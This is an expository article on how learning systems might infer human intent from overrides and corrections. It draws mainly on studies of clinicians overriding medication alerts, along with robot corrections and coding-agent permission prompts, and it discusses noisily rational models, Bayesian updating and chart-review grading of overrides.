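# What human overrides and corrections tell a learning system about intent

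## What an override is and how a learning system reads one

An override is a person's decision to proceed despite a system's warning, or to replace what the system was doing. Doctors override drug warnings, and drivers take the wheel from automated cars. Researchers in robotics and machine learning treat such acts as evidence of what people want, because a system could learn from them without anyone having to write those wants down. The strength of this evidence depends on what caused the override, which logs seldom record.

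A doctor orders a drug, and a window warns that it interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor clicks "override", picks a reason from a menu and goes on to the next order. The patient may have taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may have had a full waiting room and never read the warning. In either case, a program that learns from the log receives one line, and the obvious label for it is "warning unwanted".

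In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) used 6,453 prescriptions that had set off alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan to train several models to predict whether a physician would accept or reject an alert. The models used details such as the diagnosis, the drug and the physician. The best one scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers suggest that a hospital could show the alerts that the model expects a physician to accept, withhold or soften the rest, and list all of them in a weekly email. But the training did not take into account whether an alert was right for the patient. Even if a model predicted every response correctly, a hospital that followed it would withhold or soften valid alerts that a tired physician would have dismissed.

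The idea is still current. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, lists proposed remedies for alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts become less responsive to them. One remedy is a system that learns each prescriber's habits and suppresses alerts accordingly. The review reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible.

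### Overrides, corrections and the easiest way to go on

Some overrides show what the person wanted instead. These are *corrections*, such as a push on a robot arm or an edit to a text. *Intervention* is the broadest term and covers any act by which a person stops, takes over or changes a system's behaviour while it runs, such as pressing a robot's off switch or rejecting an AI agent's next command.

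These words sort acts by what the person does to the system. For a learner, how much effort the act takes matters at least as much. A doctor who overrides an alert and a programmer who approves an agent's request have both given the *default response*, the one that lets work continue with the least effort, even though the doctor seems to defy the computer and the programmer seems to go along with it.

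The design of the software determines which response to an alert takes the least effort. At the Sydney hospital surveyed in *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), an alert window blocked the doctor's work until the doctor acknowledged it by choosing an override reason from a drop-down list. In the Boston practices studied in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), a doctor warned of a serious interaction could either cancel the order or override the warning and pick a coded reason. Cancelling also takes only a click, but the patient still needs treatment, so the doctor must then find another drug.

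A *permission prompt*, an AI agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action, works the same way. The agent carries on if the programmer approves, but a programmer who rejects the action has to work out what the agent should do instead.

| Setting | Default response | Response that costs effort |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alert that blocks the screen | Override and keep the order | Cancel and find another treatment |
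| Drug alert shown as text beside the order | Place the order as written | Change the order |
| Permission prompt from a coding agent | Approve | Reject and redirect |
| Robot arm or automated vehicle in motion | Let it continue | Push the arm, take the wheel |

Takeovers and rejections therefore tend to carry more information than default responses. They take effort, so the person usually has a reason, though not always a good one. A default response could mean that the person agreed or that they had stopped paying attention.

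### Scoring what a person wants

To learn from any of these acts, a program has to represent what a person wants. It usually does this with a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The person knows the rule, or at least acts on it, and the program tries to infer it. Most reward functions in this literature are built from *features*, measurable aspects of behaviour such as a cup's height above a table.

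*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical reward function for a robot that carries a cup of coffee near a seated person. The reward is a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for the person's own effort. Suppose the person gives a weight of 5 to keeping the cup upright and 2 to keeping it close to the table, with each feature running from 0 to 1. A path that keeps the cup perfectly upright but far too high scores 5, and a low path with the cup on its side scores 2. The robot is not given the weights, but a push on its arm is evidence about them.

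The learner also needs a rule that connects the reward to the act. People do not always pick the best option, so the standard assumption is the *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model: people choose better options more often, with probability rising exponentially in the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form that, once each option stands for a single known outcome, comes to

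$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $r(c)$ is its reward, and the sum runs over every option the person had. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks options with higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the chance of picking a lower-reward option approaches zero.

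With two options the formula depends only on the difference between their rewards. For the doctor's alert it becomes

$$P(\text{override}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r_{\text{override}} - r_{\text{cancel}})}}$$

Suppose going ahead is worth 3 to the doctor and cancelling is worth 2, a difference of 1. The model predicts an override 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 88% of the time if $\beta$ is 2. If the two options are worth the same, it predicts an override 50% of the time, whatever $\beta$ is.

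Effort can reverse the prediction. Suppose the doctor thinks cancelling is better for the patient by 1, but the effort of finding another drug subtracts 1.5. Going ahead now scores higher by 0.5, and at $\beta = 2$ the model predicts an override 73% of the time. A learner that leaves effort out of the reward will interpret that override as a preference for the drug combination.

The formalism that Jeon and colleagues propose also covers acts that do not look like choices. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to do nothing. Each option stands for a course of events, in which the robot either stays where it is or carries on with its plan. The robot can infer that the person preferred it to stay where it is. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the set of options directly. The designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

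### From one click to a belief

The formula starts with what a person wants and gives the probability of each action. A learner has to infer what the person wants from an action, which it can do with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence. The learner starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the chance that a person with that reward function would have acted as this one did, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

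Take two candidates. Under "needless", the doctor has good grounds to go ahead, and overriding is worth 1 more than cancelling. Under "useful", cancelling is worth 1 more. Set $\beta$ to 2 and begin with even odds. A doctor for whom the alert is needless overrides it with probability 0.88, and one for whom it is useful does so with probability 0.12. After one override, then,

$$P(\text{needless} \mid \text{override}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88$$

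A learner that started at 20% because pharmacists had vetted the alert would move to about 65%. A second override moves the learner that started at even odds from 88% to 98%, but only if the two clicks are independent given the reward. They are not independent if a doctor who has stopped reading the alerts makes both clicks within seconds.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\beta$. If the learner had set it to 0.5, the same two overrides would have raised its confidence only to 73%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows, with theory and experiments, that overestimating $\beta$ is especially harmful, because the learner treats careless acts as careful ones and grows confident in the wrong reward. Estimating $\beta$ from the person's behaviour avoids much of the damage. The paper also reports that a noisily rational model with a learned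 $\beta$ can approximate many known human biases.

Some criticisms concern the Boltzmann model's assumptions rather than the value chosen for $\beta$. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of each option. A doctor who has not read an alert does not know what it warns of, and so does not meet this condition. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object to using a fixed $\beta$ when training language models on human comparisons of their answers. They argue that a fixed value treats all human error as uniform noise, whereas real biases vary with the situation. They propose using a language model to estimate how likely each comparison is to reflect a bias, and lowering $\beta$ for the suspect ones.

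Lowering $\beta$ does not make the model account for habit, because it pushes the predicted choices towards 50/50. A doctor who clicks through every alert unread overrides nearly every time, and the two-option formula can produce such regularity only from a strong and steady preference. However, if the doctor would override 95% of the time whether the alert was needless or useful, the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule are equal, and a learner that began at even odds should stay there. The full model of an override log has to account for such habits.

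### Deliberate, about what, and right

A learner needs to consider separately whether a recorded click was deliberate, what it was about, and whether it was right, because the record alone doesn't distinguish these questions.

Whether an act was deliberate varies from person to person and from prompt to prompt. Baysari and colleagues asked doctors how often they read alerts, and 33 answered. Nine always did, four never did, and the rest fell in between. Only about 3% of the hospital's doctors took part, so the survey is poor evidence of how common each habit is, but it does show that the same click can come from a doctor who read the alert or from one who didn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve nearly all permission prompts, and suggests that many do so by reflex, though most of the prompts probably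 concern safe commands. Users reject whole plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. A high rate of default responses does not by itself prove inattention, and Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, caution against using "override" as another word for fatigue or unsafe care.

Even a deliberate override may be about something other than what the learner assumes. Some of the doctors studied by Slight and colleagues typed their own reasons for overriding an alert, and four of the 18 typed reasons were that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs. Those doctors were responding to an out-of-date medication list, so their overrides don't show whether they thought the combination was safe. Other overrides are about when the alert appears or who sees it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify,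 and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that went off when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record. A learning system could fairly label an override of that alert "warning unwanted", but it should not infer that the interaction is harmless.

The same difficulty arises with robots when a person cares about something the designer left out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep cups near the table, when the robot's list of features doesn't include distance to the table. A robot that treats its list as complete will attribute the push to some other feature.

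In the medical literature, an *appropriate override* is one that independent reviewers judge to have been justified, using written criteria and often the patient's record. The quality of the alert does not determine whether the response was right. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, graded the alert and the doctor's response separately at an emergency department in Seoul, and found a few cases in which the alert was irrelevant and the response was also wrong. They also found that the log had recorded some alerts as accepted even though the doctor withdrew the order after the alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours.

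A system that infers intent from overrides has to consider whether each override was right, because a deliberate choice can work against the person's own aim. Imagine a doctor who reads a warning about prescribing sildenafil (Viagra) to a patient who takes nitroglycerin for chest pain, decides that the risk is small, and overrides the warning. This is a deliberate decision about the interaction, but the reviewers in the Boston study classed overrides of that pair as inappropriate, because together the drugs can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The doctor's goal is for the patient to get better, and a system that takes the override at face value learns the doctor's misjudgement as if it were that goal.

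An override can also be justified when the doctor never considered the warning. One doctor in the Sydney survey had given up on the alerts and checked each prescription personally. Suppose this doctor overrides an unread warning about a drug the patient stopped taking last month. A reviewer with the patient's record would call the override justified. The log can record it the same way as the sildenafil override, as an alert that was shown and overridden.

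## Medication alerts: how often clinicians override them and how often they are right

Override logs do not show which overrides were sound and which were mistaken, so researchers have used patients' records to judge them one at a time. Since the early 2000s, they have done this for alerts about allergies, drug interactions, doses, kidney function and age. The share of overrides judged appropriate differs sharply by type of alert. At one hospital, reviewers approved nearly every override of one type and almost none of another.

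### From order to alert

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks it against the patient's record, such as current drugs, allergies, age and test results. It applies a set of rules, which hospitals often buy from a vendor and sometimes adapt. If a rule matches, the software shows an alert.

The rules for drug allergy alerts can be loose. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) describe three triggers for these alerts at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. The first is an exact match, such as penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. The second is a different drug of the same class, such as codeine for a patient allergic to morphine. The third is a drug that the vendor's database places in the same allergen group, such as the diuretic furosemide for a patient allergic to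 the antibiotic Bactrim. Of the 101,492 allergy alerts that the hospital's prescribers saw in 2023, only 9.7% were exact matches.

Other systems add up risk points for each of a patient's drugs. Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, studied alerts at Geneva's university hospitals about drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Each drug scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 4 or more triggers an alert that interrupts the doctor. Amiodarone scores 3 and haloperidol 2, so prescribing both triggers the alert. The total also includes drugs that a patient may take only as needed. Of 154 alerts that the researchers examined, 72 would not have appeared if the software had counted only routine drugs.

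The doctor in Geneva then clicks "continue" or "cancel". *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) describes two Riyadh hospitals where getting past an alert took more steps. The prescriber could cancel the order, change it or override the alert. To override it, the prescriber had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add free text. A single prescription could require this several times. For example, a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths might set off several warnings about duplicate drugs.

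Some hospitals make certain alerts harder to get past than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one specialty hospital, compares three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. The overall rate of about 33% obscures these differences. The hospital assigned levels partly by type of problem, so the differences reflect the seriousness of the problems as well as how hard the alerts were to get past. When an alert is hard to get past, a withdrawn prescription is also weak evidence that the doctor agreed with the alert.

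### How reviewers grade an override

To judge overrides, a research team first writes criteria for each type of alert. The team bases them on guidelines, earlier studies and the experience of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses, and revises them until everyone agrees. In one study of intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the criteria covered whether the patient had already taken the drug at home without a recorded reaction or was receiving comfort care only, and how long the QT interval was before treatment.

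Two reviewers then read a sample of patients' records separately and decide whether each override met the criteria. They settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. To report how well the two agreed, most teams use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them says "appropriate". Suppose both reviewers call 80% of overrides appropriate. If they judged at random, they would both say "appropriate" 64% of the time and both say "inappropriate" 4% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68. If they agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

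*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful collection of such studies. It is a systematic review of 23 studies by some of the researchers who trained the alert-predicting models in Taiwan. The studies that reported a kappa had values between 0.79 and 0.97. Alsaidan and colleagues, in Riyadh, reported 0.71. Park and colleagues reached only 0.28 when they judged doctors' responses at the emergency department in Seoul.

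A kappa of 0.28 can go with high overall agreement. The Seoul reviewers ended up calling 92% of responses appropriate. If each reviewer had separately called that share appropriate, they would have agreed on about 85% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed on roughly 89%. However, they would have disagreed on a large part of the responses that at least one of them thought wrong, a small group but the one that matters most.

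### Opposite verdicts on the same click

A three-year study of hospital inpatients by Nanji and colleagues shows the clearest contrast between alert types. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, reports nearly 340,000 overrides. Clinicians at the 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 2.2% for alerts that suggested a different drug or dose based on the patient's kidney function.

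A learning system that assumed every override had the overall 60% chance of being right would badly underestimate how often doctors are right to dismiss duplicate-drug alerts. It would also treat overrides of kidney alerts as probably right, although reviewers judged almost all of them wrong.

Nanji and colleagues had earlier found similar results among outpatients. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (52.6%), and reviewers judged about half of the 600 overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share again varied widely by alert type, from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts.

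The table compares these two studies with the Boston intensive-care study, which covered 2016 and 2017, and the Riyadh study. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of alerts that clinicians overrode, and the second is the percentage of reviewed overrides that reviewers found appropriate. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Alert type | Nanji, inpatients | Nanji, outpatients | Boston intensive care | Riyadh |
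|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 52 / 98 | 29 / 82 | – | 95 / 86 |
| Allergy | 82 / 97 | 77 / 92 | 84 / 83 | 91 / 62 |
| Drug interaction | 68 / 62 | 60 / 12 | 92 / 82 | 97 / 84 |
| Kidney function | – / 2 | 78 / 12 | 97 / 88 | – |
| Patient's age | – / 26 | 79 / 39 | 2 / 14 | – |

An alert's override rate does not show how often clinicians are right to override it. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides. In intensive care, clinicians overrode so few alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients that reviewers had only 21 cases to judge, and they approved three. Intensive care clinicians overrode kidney alerts at a very high rate, and most of those overrides were appropriate.

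Overall rates and comparisons between hospitals depend on the mix of alerts. Across the 23 studies in the Poly review, the override rate ranges from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranges from 29.4% to 100%. Each end of the second range comes from a study of a single type of alert. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, in which reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts appropriate. The 100% comes from outpatient allergy alerts for patients with a recorded anaphylactic reaction. The review's range for interaction alerts starts even lower, at 0%, but that figure is based on 15 overrides, all of which clinicians had marked "inaccurate warning".

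The lowest override rate in the range, 46.2%, is the review's figure for Nanji's inpatient study, but that study's abstract reports 73.3%. The review does not explain the difference. The 73.3% covers three alert types, while the review's entry lists six, adding alerts about age, kidney function and the hospital's list of preferred drugs. For the original three types, the review gives override rates of 81.9%, 68.2% and 51.9%. Their average cannot be below 51.9%, so the 46.2% must include other alerts, unless it is a mistake.

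In the Riyadh study, Alsaidan and colleagues reviewed 307 overrides and approved 79.5% of them. They deliberately sampled similar numbers from most alert types, although duplicate-drug warnings made up about four fifths of all alerts and allergy warnings well under 1%. Weighting each type by how often clinicians overrode it raises the approved share to about 87%. Reviewers approved only 43% of overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies, so neither overall figure would help a learning system interpret one of those.

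### Why the same label can change its meaning

Sorting an override log by alert type helps, but clinicians can be right to override the same type of alert far more often in one system than in another. Researchers graded overrides of kidney alerts in a Boston hospital's intensive-care units before and after the hospital changed its software. Reviewers judged 27% of the overrides appropriate under the older system, which the hospital had built and tuned itself, and 87.5% under the commercial system that replaced it in 2015.

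About half of the overridden kidney alerts in the new system concerned potassium and magnesium. The old system had no active alerts for either, and the researchers considered the new ones clinically insignificant. A learner trained on the old system's log, with reviewers' grades attached, would have learned that doctors are usually wrong to override kidney alerts, and would then have misjudged most of the overrides in the new system's log.

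Other overrides in the same units were appropriate because the alerts didn't fit the situation. The software warned against combining two blood thinners when the doctor was switching from one to the other. It warned about the cholesterol drug simvastatin without applying the dose limit in the guidelines. It also raised allergy alerts for acetaminophen when the recorded allergy was to a tablet combining acetaminophen with oxycodone, though the patient may have reacted only to the oxycodone.

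The share of allergy alert overrides judged appropriate also varies from place to place. AHRQ PSNet (2019) summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one American health system, in which reviewers found over 96% of overrides appropriate. In Riyadh the figure was 62% for the main type of allergy alert. Duplicate-drug alerts were the least useful kind in Nanji's inpatient study, but in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, a 2025 study of a customised system, assessors rated them relevant to the patient more often than any other kind.

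An alert can also be correct by its own rules and still deserve an override. The Riyadh reviewers judged separately whether each of the 307 alerts had appeared in line with its rules and whether the doctor was right to override it. They found that 246 alerts had followed their rules and 244 overrides were right, so at least 183 alerts were both correctly displayed and rightly overridden.

### Do the overrides that reviewers reject do harm?

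The Boston intensive-care study examined 2,448 overridden alerts to test whether patients fared worse after overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate. Reviewers who did not know these judgements looked for injuries from the drugs in question and found 16.5 definite or possible injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate.

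The two headline rates each equal the unweighted average of the rates for the study's five alert types, so the 21 overrides of age alerts count as much as some 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0 per 100, still nearly a sixfold difference. For dose alerts, they were much closer, at 17.6 and 11.1 per 100.

For most of the injuries, it was also uncertain whether the drug was the cause. The reviewers found 56 injuries among the 1,636 overridden orders whose drugs reached the patient, and classed only four as definitely caused by the drug. They rated 50 of the 56 as serious, but in 36 of those, what they counted as injury was a lengthened QT interval, a warning sign on an ECG. A QT interval that was already long before treatment may have made an override more likely to fail the criteria, because the patient was a worse candidate for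 the drug, and also made the patient more likely to cross the study's threshold for injury afterwards. The statistical adjustment did not include the earlier interval.

Other evidence is limited but points the same way. Only five of the 23 studies in the Poly review compared injuries after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more after the inappropriate ones. One of them, on dose alerts in intensive care, found 5.0 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. For allergy alerts, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found just one study that specifically measured outcomes, and in that study overridden alerts seldom led to injury.

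So the reviewers' grades are related to patient outcomes, but a learning system could not replace the reviewers by using outcomes alone. In the intensive-care study, nearly nine in ten inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts were followed by no recorded injury, while a few appropriate overrides were followed by one.

### Where override rates stand now

Override rates remain high, and for allergy alerts they may have risen. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two academic centres where the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Masud and colleagues found a rate of 98.9% in 2023, but at a single Alabama hospital with different software. For drug interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8% across the available studies.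 Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and the share of overrides that reviewers called inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

These rates may still be too low, because most come from logs. An earlier study at Park and colleagues' hospital used log data and found an override rate of 61.9%. Park and colleagues found a rate of 92.9% when they read the records and counted withdrawn orders that doctors soon placed again as overrides. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the hospital had changed its drug database in between and the later study chose alerts that doctors often override. Still, 182 of the 382 cases in the sample were logged as "not overridden", and the researchers counted at least 155 of those as overrides.

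The Alabama data show how little an override reveals when doctors override almost every alert. In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, which is a fairly good reason to go ahead. Doctors overrode 98.9% of these alerts and 98.8% of the others, though they should have overridden these much more often if they were weighing that reason. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. A learner estimating whether the patient had received the drug before would put the probability at 70% both before and after seeing the override. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports on a newly installed system where users overrode every kidney alert, so a learner would have no accepted alerts to compare with the overridden ones.

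Clinicians responded very differently to a more selective alert, which warns them when a patient's genes slow the clearance of ibuprofen-like painkillers. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, reports that they overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had previously been prescribed such a painkiller and about 4% for patients who had not (the second figure is calculated from the study's counts).

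Overrides are informative here. About 60% of all the alerts concerned patients with a previous prescription, but 96% of the overridden ones did. Seeing an override would therefore raise a learner's estimate that the patient had a previous prescription from 60% to 96%, whereas the same calculation was uninformative in Alabama. The learner would only be learning about the patient's history, though, and previous use does not prove that the drug is safe for someone who clears it slowly.

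Override rates also varied by specialty. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of these alerts, family and internal medicine doctors 52%, and rheumatologists 57%. Rheumatologists may know these drugs better, or they may more often see patients who already take and need them. We can't tell from the rates alone how much each explanation contributes, and a learning system that pooled the specialties would miss the variation between them.

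### How far to trust the reviewers

Chart-review grades are the best available check on overrides, but they depend on the criteria used. Two studies with overlapping authors show how much. In their outpatient study, Nanji and colleagues counted 157,483 alerts, of which 15.8%, or about 24,900, were for drug interactions. Slight and colleagues counted 24,849 interaction alerts in the Boston primary-care practices over the same three years. Both studies reported a 60% override rate for these alerts. The two teams were probably grading overrides from largely the same set of alerts.

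According to the Poly review, Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, while Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% to be. Reviewers within each team agreed closely, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.84.

Sampling probably does not explain the gap. Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. In the outpatient kidney study, heavy overriders were, if anything, slightly less often right, so this sampling should have lowered Slight and colleagues' figure. The most likely cause is a difference in review criteria. For instance, a team that accepts a doctor's stated plan to monitor the patient will approve many overrides that a stricter team rejects. A high kappa rules out careless reviewers, but a different set of written rules could still lead to different verdicts.

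Reviewers are also limited to what somebody wrote down. A doctor may have asked the patient about an old rash, or phoned a specialist, and recorded neither. In the Geneva study, most patients had an ECG within a week of the overridden alert, which could mean that their doctors had taken the warning seriously. But only five of the ECG requests named QT risk as the reason, and 66 gave no reason. The researchers could not tell how many of the tests were responses to the alert.

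Guidelines are also an imperfect standard for judging overrides because they describe typical patients. Reviewers can allow for exceptions that the criteria include, such as comfort care, but they may still judge a doctor's sensible choice for an unusual patient to be inappropriate. They can also approve an override that was wrong. Masud and colleagues point out that a previous dose without a recorded reaction does not prove tolerance, since reactions can be delayed, subtle or missing from the notes.

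Even a fully reliable judgment that an override was appropriate would not establish intent, since a doctor can be right to override an alert without having read it. Nanji's reviewers approved 98% of duplicate-drug overrides, but some of these may have come from habit or fatigue and been right only because such alerts were nearly always unnecessary. A system that treated approval as proof of a considered choice would not detect its mistake until one of those doctors overrode an alert about a duplicate that mattered.

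## The reasons clinicians give, and what happens when alerts are retuned from overrides

A log may not show why a doctor overrode an alert, but many hospital systems also have doctors choose a reason from a menu. A learning system could then treat "the patient has taken both drugs before" differently from "I will monitor the patient". This works only if the reasons are true, and a few research teams have checked them against patients' records.

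### What doctors did after giving a reason

Slight and colleagues made the most detailed check, in a study of interaction alerts in Boston primary care. They reviewed 496 overrides, all from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the results may not hold for a typical doctor. The menu offered five reasons for overriding: the prescriber would monitor the patient, the prescriber would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", with the reason typed in.

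In about 61% of the overrides, prescribers promised to act, saying either "will monitor as recommended" (218) or "will adjust dose as recommended" (84). The reviewers excluded overrides they judged inappropriate and looked for evidence in the remaining records that prescribers had followed through. For monitoring, this meant an order for the relevant test within a set time, such as three weeks for a clotting test in a patient on warfarin. They found such an order for 43 of the 121 appropriate overrides marked "will monitor" (35.5%). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases (60%).

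Some of the others may have meant to order the test but forgot. "Will monitor" could therefore be an honest statement of the doctor's intent but a poor guide to what happened to the patient. By the study's counts, the stated reason held up less often for staff physicians, the more experienced group (about 47% of their appropriate overrides), than for other prescribers (about 75%).

A learning system could also make the opposite error with the same study's data, by taking an override as careless because the prescriber gave no reason. In 80 cases the prescriber chose "other" and typed nothing, but the reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them (87.5%). In 47 cases the patient had been prescribed both drugs together before, so "already tolerated" might have fitted, though the prescriber hadn't picked it. A reason found afterwards may not be the one the prescriber had in mind,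 but a missing reason doesn't mean the override was unjustified.

The reason a prescriber picked from the menu also affected the reviewers' verdicts. When a prescriber promised to monitor or to adjust the dose, the reviewers judged the drug combination itself, and they approved only 156 of those 302 overrides. For overrides marked "already tolerated" or "other", they went straight to checking the records. All 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 "other" overrides with no explanation ended up in the study's "appropriate" group. The overall approval rate thus depends partly on the reasons prescribers picked, which may help explain why Nanji's reviewers approved so few interaction overrides.

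### What menus collect elsewhere

Other hospitals' logs contain the same promises, and researchers sometimes take them at face value. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 33% of overrides the doctors said they would monitor the patient, and in 27% they said they would adjust the dose. The researchers concluded that doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of around 58% of the alerts, but did not investigate what happened to the patients.

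An override also isn't a rejection of the alert if the doctor sincerely promises to follow up. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. In 650 of the alert's 742 overrides, the doctor promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A doctor who plans to measure again has postponed a decision, so a learning system would be wrong to record the override as "warning unwanted".

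Menus can also leave out the most important reason. In the Alabama allergy data, the most common override reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), although the alerts were about allergies. The nine reasons that Masud and colleagues list don't include the patient having taken the drug safely before, even though most of the alerts concerned patients who had received it. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default.

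Letting prescribers type their own reasons doesn't solve this. At the Riyadh hospitals, Alsaidan and colleagues found that prescribers selected no reason in 37.7% of overrides. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were nonsense characters.

### When a doctor calls the warning inaccurate

A reason that people seldom choose might be more informative, especially if they can skip the question. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested one such reason, "inaccurate warning", in a hospital's intensive-care units, where doctors could pick from up to six reasons or override without explanation. A hospital would most like to learn from this reason because it is a complaint about the alert itself. Clinicians used it for 268 of 26,501 overrides, about 1%, and only 22 of the 493 who overrode alerts ever used it. Even the most frequent user chose it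 for only 39% of their overrides, so clinicians don't seem to have picked it by reflex.

The researchers reviewed the 93 cases that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions and judged 61 of the overrides appropriate, including 40 of the 48 allergy overrides (83%). Reviewers in the larger Boston intensive-care study also judged 83% of allergy overrides appropriate, counting those made for any reason. The two studies may have applied their criteria differently, but the comparison gives no sign that overrides marked "inaccurate warning" are more likely to be appropriate than others.

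It did lead the researchers to faults they could fix. One patient had a recorded allergy to the blood thinner heparin, and the software had stored the salt water in the heparin product as part of the allergy, so it warned against potassium chloride in salt water. The record listed another patient's reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone.

The reviewers judged none of the 15 overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate. Their criteria made this result very likely, because they counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Most of these alerts were about drugs that lengthen the QT interval. The researchers suggest that doctors may have called them inaccurate because intensive-care staff watch patients so closely. If so, "inaccurate" meant something like "we are already monitoring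 for this", and a system that deleted the rule would also remove the warning on wards with less monitoring.

Clinicians also rarely updated the record with what they knew. Staff corrected only one of the 48 allergy entries behind these alerts during the patient's stay in intensive care. The hospital's previous software had offered to delete an allergy entry when a doctor overrode an alert because the patient did not have the allergy. Such a deletion turns an override into a correction in the strict sense, because it shows what should change.

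### Switching off what people dismiss

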